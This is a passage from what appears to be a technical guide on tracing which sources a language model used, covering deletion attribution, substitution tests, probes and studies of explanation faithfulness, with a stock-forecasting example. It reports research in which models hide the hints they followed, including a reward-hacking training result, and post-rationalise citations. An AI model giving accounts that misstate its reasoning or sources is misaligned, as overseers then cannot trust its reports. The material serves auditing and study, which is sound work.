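5. Fit a weighted sum to the logits, with one weight per sentence. The weights are the attribution scores.

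In symbols, with vᵢ equal to 1 if sentence *i* is present and 0 if it is missing, the fit is

logit(p) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

The fitting method, LASSO, adds a penalty proportional to the total size of the weights, so sentences with little effect get a weight of exactly zero. This suits the problem because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. LASSO also needs few runs; in one example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 32 were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

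The runs take about 32 times as much compute as writing the response, although they can all happen at once. The engineer can reuse them to score any statement in the response, using only that statement's probability. If the output is just the word "rise", p is the probability of "rise", and the scores can reveal a sentence that made the model more confident without changing the forecast.

### Grading the scores

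Good scores should predict what happens when other sets of sentences are deleted. The *linear datamodeling score* (LDS) measures how well they do this. The tester deletes new random sets of sentences, adds up the scores of the remaining sentences each time, and compares these sums with the actual probabilities. The LDS is the rank correlation between the sums and the probabilities. It is 1 if the sums put all the deletions in the right order and about 0 if they do no better than chance.

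For example, if the linear fit uses the three-document Ostrey model's score instead of the logit and omits the LASSO penalty, it gives the press release P and the wire story W weights of 0.3 each and the analyst's note A a weight of 0.2. LIME gives the same weights when it counts all combinations equally.

| Documents kept | Sum of scores | Actual output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0.2 | 0.2 |
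| P or W | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| A with P or W | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| P and W | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| All three | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Over the eight possible combinations, the LDS is 0.81. It falls short of 1 mainly because the sums rank "P and W" above "A with P or W", when the order should be reversed. Leave-one-out scores of 0, 0 and 0.2 have a lower LDS of 0.57 because they assign no value to the guidance news.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on Wikipedia questions, questions that require several documents, and summaries of news articles. With only 32 runs, it matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and text similarity. Trinh and colleagues later measured its LDS on the same three kinds of task. For Llama 3 8B, the LDS was 0.97 on the Wikipedia questions, 0.87 on the multi-document questions and 0.94 on the news summaries, so ContextCite predicted the effects of deletion well for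 this model.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted a string of characters in an article about Tupper Lake, New York, to make the model Phi-3-mini refuse to summarise it. The model refused, but ContextCite gave its highest score to a sentence about a Vietnam War protester who set himself on fire. This apparent failure of ContextCite turned out to be a success, because the model still refused when the researchers removed the planted text.

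Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspect that the method is less reliable when many sources contain the same information. They suggest leaving a few of the random deletions out of the fit and computing the LDS on them. An engineer could run this check on a single forecast, and it would be worth doing if the prompt contained ten rewrites of one press release.

Deleting text can also change the meaning of what remains. If a sentence about Ostrey disappears, the "it" in the next sentence may seem to refer to another company.

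Deletion experiments can also miss a document's influence when the forecast follows a written explanation. Suppose the model writes, "Ostrey has raised its guidance. The shares should rise." ContextCite measures the probability of the second sentence given the first, which already contains the news. Deleting the press release may then barely change the forecast's probability, even though the whole argument came from the release. The engineer can avoid this by scoring the full response or by asking for the forecast before the explanation.

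### Changing a fact

A *substitution test* replaces one fact in a document with a false one. Suppose a press release from Ostrey raises the company's earnings guidance to $3.40 a share from the $3.00 it gave in February, and the model repeats both figures. The February figure may be in the model's weights if its training data included news from that month. The engineer changes $3.00 to $2.80 in every document in the prompt and runs the model again. If the model now writes $2.80, it took the figure from the prompt. If it still writes $3.00, the figure probably came from its weights.

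She can use the new guidance to check her editing. The model can't have learned Wednesday's $3.40 in training, so if she changes it to $3.25 and the model still writes $3.40, she has probably missed a copy in the prompt.

Deletion gives less information about the February figure:

| How the model got $3.00 | After deletion | After substitution |
|---|---|---|
| Read it in the release and could not have recalled it | The figure disappears | $2.80 |
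| Read it in the release but could have recalled it | Possibly $3.00 | $2.80 |
| Recalled it and ignored the release | $3.00 | $3.00 |

Deleting the release shows whether the model needed it to produce the figure. If the release is instead edited to contradict the model's memory, the test shows whether the model follows the release when the two disagree. But they didn't disagree in the original run, and the model may have drawn on both. The substitution result therefore applies to the original run only if the model treats the edited release much as it treated the real one.

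The engineer can also test the forecast itself by turning the raised guidance into a cut, changing $3.40 to $2.60 and rewriting the words around it. If the forecast switches from "rise" to "fall", the direction of the guidance mattered. If it stays at "rise", the model was relying on something else, such as the analyst's note.

### Six models that sometimes ignored their sources

Abbas and colleagues used substitution to measure how often models answer from memory when the prompt contains documents. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and five sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Each model answered 800 factual questions with five retrieved passages in the prompt and had to cite the passages it used.

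For each answer, the researchers looked for a number or date that also appeared in the passages but not in the question. They replaced it with a false value everywhere in the passages, including the titles, and asked the question again. If the model gave the false value, they labelled the claim contextual. If it repeated the original, they labelled the claim parametric, meaning it came from memory. For example, Qwen2.5 7B wrote that Apple released the first iPhone on June 29, 1967, because the edited passages gave that year. But the same model wrote that the Seljuk Empire began in 1037 and cited two passages, although the edited text gave 1866.

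| Model | Claims from memory | Memory claims with a citation | Other claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 6 of 498 (1.2%) | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27 of 417 (6.5%) | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 38 of 456 (8.3%) | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 35 of 426 (8.2%) | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 56 of 420 (13.3%) | 89% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70 of 446 (15.7%) | 94% | 98% |

The four larger models cited their memory claims about as readily as their other claims, so a reader can't tell from a citation whether the model used the passages. The rate tended to rise with size among the Qwen models. But Llama 3.1 8B had nearly twice the rate of the similarly sized Qwen model, so size was not the only factor.

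The rates also depend on how far the new value is from the original. The table's figures come from moving dates by 18 to 40 years. When the researchers moved them by only two to five years, the rate fell from 8.2% to 4.6% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 13.3% to 8.5% for the 14B model. Moving them by 120 to 200 years raised the rates to 16.3% and 17.6% respectively. Rejecting a date that is off by 150 years is reasonable, and Abbas and colleagues accept that their rates partly measure resistance to implausible evidence. The smallest change is therefore the fairest test, so an engineer working on Ostrey should change $3.00 to $2.80 rather than to $30.

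The number of worked examples in the prompt also affected the rate. The researchers normally showed the model two examples of a cited answer. For Qwen2.5 7B, the rate was 5.4% with no examples and 12.6% with four. The number of retrieved passages made no clear difference.

In about a quarter of the 14B model's cases, the answer gave the false value but also gave a value from memory and said that the source seemed wrong. Abbas and colleagues count these 140 claims as contextual because the answers report the planted value. Without them, the model's rate would be 20.0% instead of 13.3%. Three human annotators judged 120 of this model's answers, and their majority vote matched the automatic labels 82.8% of the time. Most of the disagreements were over answers that gave both values, which the annotators thought came from memory.

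### The titles that doubled the estimates

In the first version of their experiment, Abbas and colleagues edited the text of the passages but not the titles. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" might then give the year as 2029 in its text. A model that answered "2016" could have read it in the title, but the test counted the answer as coming from memory.

The researchers found the mistake when human judges disagreed with 18 of 97 labels. It had caused 15 of the 18 disagreements. The true value was still visible in a title or the question in 31% to 95% of the claims first labelled as memory, depending on the test. Correcting the error lowered the rate from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5 7B, from 12.4% to 6.5% for the 1.5B model, and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama.

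In financial news, the original $3.00 could remain in many more places, including a headline, a table, the wire story, a summary and an analyst's note. It could also be worked out from a percentage, since a rise of 13.3% to $3.40 implies a starting point of $3.00. An engineer who misses one of these will conclude that the news didn't affect the model's prediction, when it may have.

The corrected rates still come from small models and a narrow kind of fact. About 70% of the answers contained a number or date that the researchers could edit. On two other sets of questions, which called for long explanations or lists, the share was 16.5% and 21.8%, and the test found four and three memory claims, respectively. Between 19% and 24% of the edited cases had no usable result, usually because the model gave neither the original nor the edited value. If those cases differ from the rest, the true rates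 could be higher or lower.

A fund could still run a substitution test on a larger commercial model, using its own prompts, because the test requires only the model's answers. This would show the fund how its model behaves on Ostrey's figures, which is more useful to it than a rate measured on questions about films and empires.

### Looking for memory without editing the documents

Editing and rerunning every answer takes a lot of computation, so Abbas and colleagues tested whether any signal that needs less could identify the claims that came from memory. They scored each signal by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen claim from memory as more suspicious than a randomly chosen claim from the context. A perfect signal scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5.

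| Signal | Average AUROC over six models |
|---|---|
| Whether a passage entails the claim | 0.51 |
| Largest effect of removing one passage | 0.61 |
| Probability of the sentence with and without the passages | 0.67 |
| Model's uncertainty at the disputed value, with and without the passages | 0.79 |

Entailment checking did no better than chance. Abbas and colleagues explain that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer, so the check passes. That argument is sound for ordinary use but doesn't fully explain this result, because the edits had removed the original value from every passage. A claim made from memory therefore contradicted the passage it cited, and a good entailment model should have detected the contradiction. For Qwen2.5 7B, the checker gave memory claims higher average support than the others, 0.33 against 0.21. The researchers tried four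 checkers, with similar results. The experiment therefore also exposes a weakness in the checkers, which seem to have relied more on the topic than on the number.

Leave-one-out was only slightly better than chance. Removing a passage takes away support for every possible answer at once, and the model can often get the same value from another passage or from memory. ContextCite, with 64 random deletions for each claim, scored 0.507 on Qwen2.5 7B, the only model the researchers ran it on. This is consistent with its high LDS in other tests, because the LDS measures how well scores predict the effects of deletion, and those effects don't reliably show whether a claim came from memory.

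Deletion is much better at picking out the passages that contain an answer. *The Laws of Context Allocation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared leave-one-out deletion with measures of text similarity on this task. When the other passages came from unrelated searches, similarity scored almost perfectly. When they came from the same search but contained no answer, two standard similarity measures fell to chance, while leave-one-out's AUROC dropped by only about 0.01. An engineer sorting through articles about Ostrey faces the second case, because all the articles mention the company but most don't cover the new guidance.

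Liu, Wang and colleagues also estimate that measured use of the evidence falls by roughly 38% each time the number of documents in the prompt doubles. A low score in a prompt with a hundred articles is therefore not comparable with the same score in a prompt with three.

### Knowing a figure and using it

The best signal in the comparison looks at a single position in the answer, where the model writes the disputed value. Suppose the model is about to write $3.00. The program computes the probability of each possible next token there, once with the documents in the prompt and once without. It then measures how spread out the probabilities are, using *entropy*:

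H = −Σ p log p

Entropy is high when the model spreads probability over many tokens and low when one token has nearly all of it. If adding the documents reduces entropy sharply, they gave the model new information, but if entropy was already low without them, the model could probably have produced the figure from what it learned in training.

Measuring at one position works better than averaging over the sentence, because most of the words in a sentence contain no information about where the figure came from. However, the disputed value had been identified in advance. When the program had to search all the numbers in an answer for the most suspicious one, the AUROC for Qwen2.5 7B fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

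A bigger problem is that the signal detects whether the model could have produced a value from memory, which doesn't show that it did. Qwen2.5 7B could produce the value without any passages for 220 of the claims. For 191 of these, its answer matched the edited passage, and only 29 came from memory. Of the 205 claims whose value it could not produce without passages, six came from memory. A detector that flagged every value the model could produce without passages would therefore catch 29 of the 35 claims that came from memory, but 87% of its flags would be wrong.

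Signals measured only with the documents present did no better than chance on five of the six models. When the release is in the prompt, the model is confident about $3.00 whether it copies the figure from the release or recalls it from training.

Abbas and colleagues also calculated whether it would be worth flagging suspicious citations for users. If missing a memory claim is c times as costly as a false alarm, flagging pays only when the share of correct flags is above

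1 / (1 + c)

If a missed claim and a false alarm count equally, the threshold is 0.5, and the best detector reached 0.45. If a missed claim counts five times as much, the threshold falls to about 0.17. With that weighting, flagging about a third of the 14B model's claims cut the weighted total of errors by 46%. A fund that mainly wants to avoid trading on outdated figures might find that worthwhile, but it would have to accept many false alarms.

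### Citations that follow planted words

Abbas and colleagues report lower rates than an earlier experiment, but the two experiments measured different things. In the earlier one, Wallat and colleagues found post-rationalisation in up to 57% of citations from Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to answer from documents.

Wallat and colleagues had the model answer questions from five retrieved Wikipedia passages, with citations. They took a short phrase that the model had supported with a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of another document that gave no evidence for the claim. Then they reran the model and checked whether it cited the altered document for that phrase.

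| Document that received the phrase | Share of cases in which the model cited it |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| A document the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |
| A document the model had cited for something else | 55% |

The shares cover only the 63% to 70% of cases in which the new answer contained the old phrase. They suggest the model often chose citations by finding matching words in documents on the right topic. In the Ostrey case, such a model might cite a month-old article for the new guidance because it contains the words "raised guidance".

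This is good evidence that citations can be unreliable, but it doesn't show that the answers came from memory. The model could have read a fact in one passage and then cited another that contained the same words. Abbas and colleagues would count that claim as contextual, while Wallat and colleagues would count the citation as post-rationalised. The 57% also describes citations to documents that the researchers had altered to attract citations, so it is not an estimate of how many citations are unfaithful in normal use.

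Abbas and colleagues make both of these points when they compare the rates. They also mention the unedited titles, which had pushed their first estimates to between 12% and 22%. That error explains why their first estimates were closer to the older figures from Wallat and colleagues, but it can't explain the older figures, since Wallat and colleagues did not replace any values. The two results are compatible because a model may usually read its answers from the documents and still be unreliable about which document it cites.

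### Documents the model has already learned

Trinh and colleagues approached the same problem by controlling what the model had learned. They took 1,987 multiple-choice computer security questions from the WMDP benchmark and gathered six passages for each. Three passages came from documents they then used to train the model further, and three came from documents they kept out of this training. They tested whether four attribution methods, including ContextCite, could separate the passages whose content was now in the model's weights from the passages that were only in the prompt.

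None of the four methods could distinguish an irrelevant passage from one the model had memorised. The best was right 52% of the time, when guessing would be right half the time. Three of the four, including ContextCite, scored well on the LDS in the same paper, which Trinh and colleagues see as a weakness of the LDS. Both the methods and the LDS rely on removing text, so a method can score well without being able to make this distinction.

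The methods were not presented as able to make this distinction, and Trinh and colleagues had to write the rules that turned scores into labels. Better rules might improve the results slightly. The labels also record where a passage came from, not which source the model used for a particular answer. But the result agrees with the low AUROC for deletion in the substitution experiments, and it comes from a different design and models of up to 32 billion parameters.

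The experiment also shows that a passage's score can depend heavily on whether the researcher keeps only that passage or removes only that passage. For the largest model before the extra training, keeping only the passage that ContextCite ranked highest recovered 57% of the accuracy gained from all six. Removing only that passage reduced the gain by just 7%, because the others could largely replace it. The same is true of the press release and wire story in the Ostrey example.

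### Reading the source from inside the model

Some researchers hope to avoid experiments on the prompt by examining the model's *hidden states*, the lists of numbers it computes while processing text. If using information from the prompt and recalling it from training produce different patterns in these numbers, a small classifier, called a *probe*, could learn to tell them apart.

Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained such a probe on cases where only one source was available. They took passages from Wikipedia and checked whether the model could name a person, place or other entity without seeing the passage. They removed the names it could supply, so that it had to recall them, and left in the names it couldn't, so that it had to read them. They built about 25,000 examples for each of three models and recorded the hidden states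 as the model began its answer.

The best probes scored up to 0.96 on F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect. A classifier given only the text scored about 0.66, so some of the probes' accuracy came from the wording of the examples. The researchers then made the task harder by putting the correct answer into an unrelated passage. A simple probe dropped to 0.724 and a more complex one to 0.541, which suggests that the complex probe had mostly learned to detect when the answer appeared in the prompt.

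When the model could have used either source, the probe classified 87% of answers as coming from the passage. Brink and colleagues interpret this as evidence that models prefer the passage. They may be right, but they had no independent labels to check the classifications against, because their method creates labels only by removing one of the sources. Cases where both sources are available are also the ones that matter most for Ostrey's $3.00. For a single output, the probe gives a guess whose error rate is known only for Wikipedia names where one source was missing. It can't establish where a guidance figure came from, partly because its training examples excluded numbers and dates. The probe also needs access to hidden states and has to be retrained for each model.

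Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, compared a model's hidden states with and without a document in the prompt. They used the difference to predict whether the document had been in the model's training data. Across nine versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen, their method's AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.95, compared with 0.55 to 0.60 for methods based on the probability the model assigned to the text.

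The training documents in the main test were Wikipedia passages from before March 2017, and the non-training documents dated from after February 2018. The detector may therefore have learned to recognise older text. Comparing passages on similar topics changed the AUROC by no more than 0.06, but that control doesn't remove the difference in age. The signal also fell sharply on another benchmark. Yu and colleagues attribute this drop to flaws in how that benchmark separates its two groups.

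Even a perfect version of this detector would show only that the model had seen a document in training and so could have answered from memory. Yu and colleagues state that their method doesn't certify which source a particular answer used. For Wednesday's press release, the date already rules out training exposure. The detector would be more useful for Ostrey's February announcement, where a positive result could show the engineer that the model may have answered from memory and that a substitution test is worth running.

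Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How do LLMs cite?*, studied how post-rationalised citations arise inside one model with 8 billion parameters. According to Abbas and colleagues, they found that the model produces citations through shallow rules of thumb, in a process that runs alongside the one producing the answer. If so, a model could take the guidance from Ostrey's release and cite the wire story, or produce a figure learned in training and cite the release, with no step linking the citation to the figure's real source. This would help explain why citations in Command R+ followed planted words, although Command R+ is much larger and may work differently. Because the finding describes how one model generally cites, it doesn't show whether any particular citation names the right document.

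## The model's own account of the news it used

Citations are only one way in which a model can account for its sources. Many forecasts also come with a written explanation, such as "Ostrey's shares should rise because the company raised its guidance". What such a sentence can reveal depends on when it was written and by which model:

- Reasoning written before the answer. The model sets out an argument and then writes "rise". A language model produces text one token at a time, and each token depends on the earlier ones, so the argument can affect the forecast.
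- A rationale requested afterwards. The model writes "rise" and then a sentence of explanation. The sentence can't have affected the forecast, but it may still be accurate if the model has kept some information about how it reached the answer.
- A narrative by a second model. A program calculates attribution scores for the forecast, and a language model turns the scores into prose. The second model has no information about the first one's computation beyond what it receives from the program.

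### Hints that models leave out

To test a model's written reasoning, researchers often add something to the prompt that changes the model's answer, then check whether the reasoning mentions it. Turpin and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, the correct option in every worked example was (A), and in another, the user suggested an answer. When these cues pointed to wrong answers, accuracy on 13 reasoning tasks fell by up to 36 percentage points. Turpin and colleagues read 426 explanations that supported the wrong answers the cues pointed to, and only one mentioned the cue.

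In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers tested two models trained to reason at length before answering, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The six kinds of hint included a user's suggestion and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so length is not evidence that an explanation is complete.

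They also trained a model in six settings that rewarded it for choosing a wrong answer suggested by a hint. The model learned to follow the hint more than 99% of the time, but in five of the settings it mentioned the hint in fewer than 2% of cases.

These rates come from older models, and they don't show how often a forecasting model fails to mention a news article it used. Training may discourage a model from writing that it copied an answer from hidden metadata, but citing a press release is an acceptable way to justify a forecast. With news, the opposite error may be more common, where the model cites a release that made no difference to its forecast, as in the engineer's deletion experiment. Hint tests can't detect that error because they count only cases in which the added text changed the answer.

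Another test checks whether the answer depends on the written reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short or inserted a mistake into it, then had the model finish. The effect on the answer varied widely between tasks, and on most tasks larger models' answers depended less on the written reasoning.

The engineer could do the same by changing "raised its guidance" to "cut its guidance" in the model's reasoning. If the model still writes "rise", the forecast didn't depend on that sentence, though it may have depended on the press release, which remains in the prompt.

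### What determines the source a model names

A user can also ask a model directly whether an answer came from the document or from its own knowledge. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, investigated how models produce the reply. They considered three mechanisms:

1. The model rereads the document. If so, changing the document after the model has answered should change the reply.
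2. The model infers the source by comparing its answer with what it knows. If so, two runs with the same question and answer should give the same reply.
3. The model uses a trace left by its earlier computation. If so, moving that trace from one run to another should move the reply with it.

The experiment relies on the *KV cache*, where a language model stores numbers as it processes text. For each token, the cache holds two lists of numbers, called a key and a value, which the model uses when processing later tokens. These numbers depend on all the text before the token, so the word "Paris" leaves different numbers in the cache after a sentence about France than after a sentence about snow. Researchers can therefore change the stored numbers without changing the words.

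Afendulev and colleagues started with 155 simple facts, such as capitals and chemical symbols, and four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each model read a one-sentence document, answered a question and then named its source. Its instructions were to follow a relevant document even if the document contradicted what it knew. For the capital of France, the expected results were:

| Document | Answer | Source the model names |
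|---|---|---|
| Gives Paris as the capital of France | Paris | Document |
| Gives Tokyo as the capital of France | Tokyo | Document |
| Gives the capital of Canada | Paris | Own knowledge |
| Describes melting snow | Paris | Own knowledge |

The researchers first removed the document's entries from the cache, or replaced them with those of another document, after the model had answered but before they asked about the source. They kept the entries for the question and answer. None of the replies changed in any of the four models. A model that had answered "Tokyo" still named the document as its source, even when the document in the cache was about Canada. The models could quote the replacement document, so the edit had worked. Rereading the document therefore can't fully explain how the models name their source.

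They then took pairs of runs with the same question and answer but different documents. In one run, the model had read that Paris is the capital of France and named the document as its source. In the other, it had read about snow and named its own knowledge. The researchers copied the cache entries for the question and answer from one run into the other. Every reply switched to match the run that supplied the entries, while copying entries between runs of the same type, as a control, changed none. Since the words "Paris" and "capital of France" were identical in both runs, the model can't have inferred the source from the answer alone. With Wikipedia paragraphs, 97.2% to 100% of replies matched the run that supplied the entries.

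Afendulev and colleagues also looked for the part of the stored numbers that carries this information. For the two smaller models, they averaged the values from runs with a supporting document and from runs with an irrelevant one, and took the difference, d. They then added or subtracted a multiple of d from the values V for the question and answer:

V′ = V ± α × d

With α at 3, this reversed between 98.9% and 100% of replies, depending on the model and the type of document. Random changes of the same size reversed at most 1.1%. In another test, the researchers transplanted the whole question-and-answer cache but restored the original numbers along the fitted directions for both keys and values. Only 1.1% of replies then changed for one model and none for the other, so most of the cache had little effect on the reply.

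When the researchers applied the same adjustment while the models were answering, it also switched 51% to 85% of answers from the document's value to the remembered one, or the reverse, even though the instructions favoured the original source. This suggests that the state behind the reply is related to how the model chooses between its sources.

These results support the third mechanism, but they don't show that the reply is accurate. The trace might record only that a relevant document was available, not that the model used it. In the first row of the table, the model names the document even though it would have answered "Paris" without it, and the experiment doesn't establish whether it was right to name it. Ostrey's February guidance of $3.00 presents the same problem if the figure is in both the release and the model's weights.

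The researchers also kept only runs in which the answer and the reply matched the table, so that each edit had a known starting point. They usually kept more than 90% of runs, but excluding the rest means the experiment can't measure how often models name the wrong source. The experiment also used only one wording of the source question.

Suppose the engineer deletes Ostrey's release from a saved conversation, sends the edited text to the model and asks which documents it used. The model will process the question and the old forecast again without the release, creating new cache entries for them. Its reply will therefore depend on a computation that was not part of the original run. To get an answer based on the original computation, she has to ask before editing the conversation, and she would still need to test that answer.

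### Narratives written from SHAP values

A second language model has no such trace, so its account can be only as good as the scores it receives. *Reasoning Externalization for Faithful Large Language Model Narratives of Stock Return Predictions* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) studied how well language models describe such scores. The forecasts came from XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. It predicted each US share's return for the next month from 30 measures of price, momentum, volatility and trading, none of them news. Its forecasts weren't strong, with an average correlation of 0.036 between its ranking of shares and the actual ranking.

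A program calculated SHAP values for each forecast. It also worked out each input's share of the total SHAP importance in every month:

share of input j = average |SHAP value of j| / sum of these averages over all inputs

The averages cover all the shares in the sample. The program stored the results in a registry, with an identifier for each item. A language model then wrote a narrative and a structured list of its factual claims, each with the identifier of its evidence. Software checked each claim against the registry. Kim and colleagues call the proportion of correct claims "evidence faithfulness".

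They gave the language model progressively more help. The results for Qwen3-32B were:

| Evidence provided | All claims correct | Trend claims correct | Claims about rank changes correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six monthly importance shares for each input | 70% | 34% | 53% |
| Also the calculated changes and trends | 90% | 99% | 57% |
| Also a list of inputs that overtook others | 99.6% | 93% | 100% |

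The language model was poor at working out trends from a series of numbers but much better at repeating trends that a program had already calculated. Errors in these narratives can be serious. Kim and colleagues cite an audit of credit-risk reports by Pratama and Tseng that found reversed SHAP signs, omitted major inputs and inputs that were not in the evidence.

The score of 99.6% measures only how well the claims match the registry. Kim and colleagues don't change the inputs and compare the forecasts to test whether the SHAP values explain the forecasting model well. If the SHAP values are misleading, a narrative that matches the registry perfectly will be misleading in the same way.

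A narrative can mislead even when the scores behind it are correct. Suppose momentum has an average absolute SHAP value of 2 in both March and August, while the total for all other inputs falls from 8 to 6. Momentum's share rises from 20% to 25%, so a narrative that described momentum as more important would pass the check. A reader would probably conclude that the model now responds more strongly to momentum, although its average contribution has not changed. The share also covers the whole market, so it doesn't show whether momentum raised or lowered the forecast for Ostrey.

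The study also shows how people's opinions of an explanation can differ from its accuracy. In one version, the narrative included past periods in which SHAP importance had changed in a similar way, along with what the market did next. Ten evaluators rated this version 3.62 out of 5 on average, against 3.16 without the history, but a slightly smaller share of its claims was correct (98.9%). The past periods were also only about 1% better than randomly selected ones at indicating the next month's market return in the configuration the researchers chose. With ten evaluators, the difference in ratings may be chance, but the added history did little to justify a higher rating.

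### GPT-4's choice of sentences

Other researchers have asked a model which parts of a press release matter for a forecast. An abstract on Dexin Zhou's website describes a study with Li and Tu that used 2,344 earnings press releases to examine what influences GPT's selection of information. *The Promise and Peril of Generative AI* (Li, Tu and Zhou, 2024) is a longer paper that appears to be a later version of that study. It used 6,848 releases from 1,000 companies, issued within about a year of GPT-4 Turbo's training cutoff in April 2023.

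GPT-4 received each release and the company's recent financial statements. The researchers prompted it to name the three sentences most relevant to forecasting earnings, choose three financial ratios or trends, and then forecast the next quarter's earnings. The "selection" in the study is therefore GPT-4's own list. The researchers didn't remove the listed sentences to see whether the forecast changed.

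The sentences GPT-4 listed as important came earlier than the average sentence in the same release, were about 35 words longer, and contained more numbers and more guidance. This is good evidence of what GPT-4 writes when asked for important sentences, but weaker evidence of how it made the forecast, because it could have taken the same earnings figures from the financial statements.

Li and colleagues recognise that GPT-4 might list one set of sentences and rely on others, so they asked it to justify each choice and made word clouds from the justifications. The prominent words fitted the task, and the researchers conclude that the reported selections are consistent with GPT-4's internal processing. But a model that listed sentences because they seemed plausible would also give plausible justifications. GPT-4 wrote both the list and the justifications on request, so their agreement can't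 show what the forecast depended on.

The study does contain some indirect evidence that GPT-4 used the sentences it listed. GPT-4's forecasts were less accurate than those of human analysts, with average errors of 4.8% of the share price against 3.2%, but the gap was smaller when the listed sentences came early in the release and contained many numbers. However, releases that put the important numbers first may simply be easier to forecast from, and the correlation between sentence position and the accuracy gap was small, at 0.06.

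The prompt had GPT-4 write its list before the forecast, which may have made it rely more on the listed sentences than it otherwise would have. GPT-4 may therefore use the release differently when a fund asks only for a forecast.

To test the list directly, an engineer would delete the three listed sentences and repeat the forecast, then restore them and do the same with three others of similar length, position and numerical content. If GPT-4's list is informative, the first deletion should change the forecast more. The engineer would also have to remove the same facts from the financial statements, because GPT-4 could otherwise still use them there.

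Li and colleagues asked GPT-4 to forecast earnings as a number and also to state whether they would rise or fall. The stated direction was right 47.7% of the time, and the direction implied by the number was right 49.3% of the time. If both figures cover the same releases, GPT-4's stated direction must have contradicted its number at least occasionally. Anyone using such forecasts can check for this weakness in the model's account automatically, without a further experiment.

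### Accuracy by topic

Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, used GPT-4 to rate news headlines about 4,123 US companies as good, bad or neutral for the share price. The headlines dated from October 2021 to May 2024, after the training data for the version they tested had ended. To apply what they call an interpretability framework, they sorted the news into themes with a topic model, which groups texts by the words they share, and compared GPT-4's performance across the themes. This framework does not address which sources GPT-4 used.

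For earnings reports and clinical trials, GPT-4's ratings matched the first price reaction well but predicted little of the movement afterwards. For insider share transactions, the ratings also predicted later movement. A trading strategy based on GPT-4 beat one based on GPT-3.5 by 25.2 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) on the first reaction to insider transactions, but by only 0.2 basis points for dividend announcements.

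Lopez-Lira and Tang interpret the pattern as a sign that larger models help most where news requires complex reasoning. They may be right, but a breakdown by topic only shows where a model is accurate, not which words produced its ratings. GPT-4 could do well on insider transactions because it weighs the size of a purchase and the seniority of the buyer, or because it responds to the word "buys". Either way, it would rate most headlines the same. Changing a large purchase to a trivial one and comparing the ratings could distinguish the two explanations.

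The model's own explanations couldn't have caused the ratings either. According to slides by Lopez Lira (2024), the prompt asks for "YES", "NO" or "UNKNOWN" on the first line and a one-sentence explanation on the next. This order makes the ratings easy to collect, but it also means that GPT-4 had given its rating before it wrote any of the explanation.

### Explanations for why models disagree

Cheng, Hu and Li (2026), in *When Machines Disagree*, draw stronger conclusions from such rationales. They gave 133,867 headlines from 2023 and 2024 to models from six providers. Each model filled in a table with one row each for the next day, week and month. Each row had a label (good, bad or unknown), a sentiment score and an explanation of under 30 words.

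The models often disagreed. One headline reported that AMC, a cinema company, had sold its stake in a Saudi joint venture and moved to a licensing partnership. Four models labelled this good for the next day and two labelled it bad. To find out why models disagree, Cheng and colleagues took the 1,000 headlines with the most disagreement in each year. They used a language model to reduce each explanation to a short cause and effect. Then they converted these phrases into vectors and measured how similar they were between pairs of models:

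| | Same label | Different labels |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of causes | 0.391 | 0.295 |
| Similarity of effects | 0.370 | 0.250 |

Both differences are statistically significant. Cheng and colleagues conclude that models disagree because their underlying reasoning differs and not because of random noise.

The same pattern would appear if the labels came first and the reasons were made to fit. A model that has written "good" or "bad" will usually go on to describe an effect that matches. Two explanations for the same label will then resemble each other more than explanations for different labels, even if both models chose their labels at random. The prompt that extracted the causes and effects also included the label, so the extracting model could have fitted its wording to the label too.

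To estimate how much of the gap comes from this, the researchers could assign labels at random, ask each model to explain its assigned label, and repeat the comparison. The original gap would support their conclusion about reasoning only if it were larger than the gap with random labels.

Cheng and colleagues also report that models differ in how they connect causes to labels. When the cause was technological, for instance, the models from Google and Mistral more often answered "good", while Anthropic's tended towards "bad". This consistent difference is evidence that the connection isn't pure noise, but it doesn't show that the cause given in the explanation produced the label.

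The AMC headline could directly test whether the models' explanations are accurate. Of the four models that labelled it good for the next day, Mistral cited the sale of the stake, and the other three cited the licensing or strategic shift. If their explanations are accurate, deleting the part about licensing should make those three less positive and have little effect on Mistral.

### Testing a stated reason

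Untested explanations are still useful. When a forecast draws on many articles, the engineer can use the model's stated reason to choose which two or three to test first. She can also catch a misreading, such as a claim that Ostrey cut its guidance, by comparing the explanation with the release. Explanations can also reveal a conflict between a document and the model's memory, as Qwen2.5 14B's remarks about the edited passages did.

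Asking for the explanation several times is not a test, because even explanations as stable as Karaoglu and Gowda's summaries can be wrong. To test a reason, the engineer has to turn it into a prediction about what the model will do when the news is different:

1. Save the prompt, the forecast and the reason. Run the unchanged prompt several times to see how much the forecast varies on its own.
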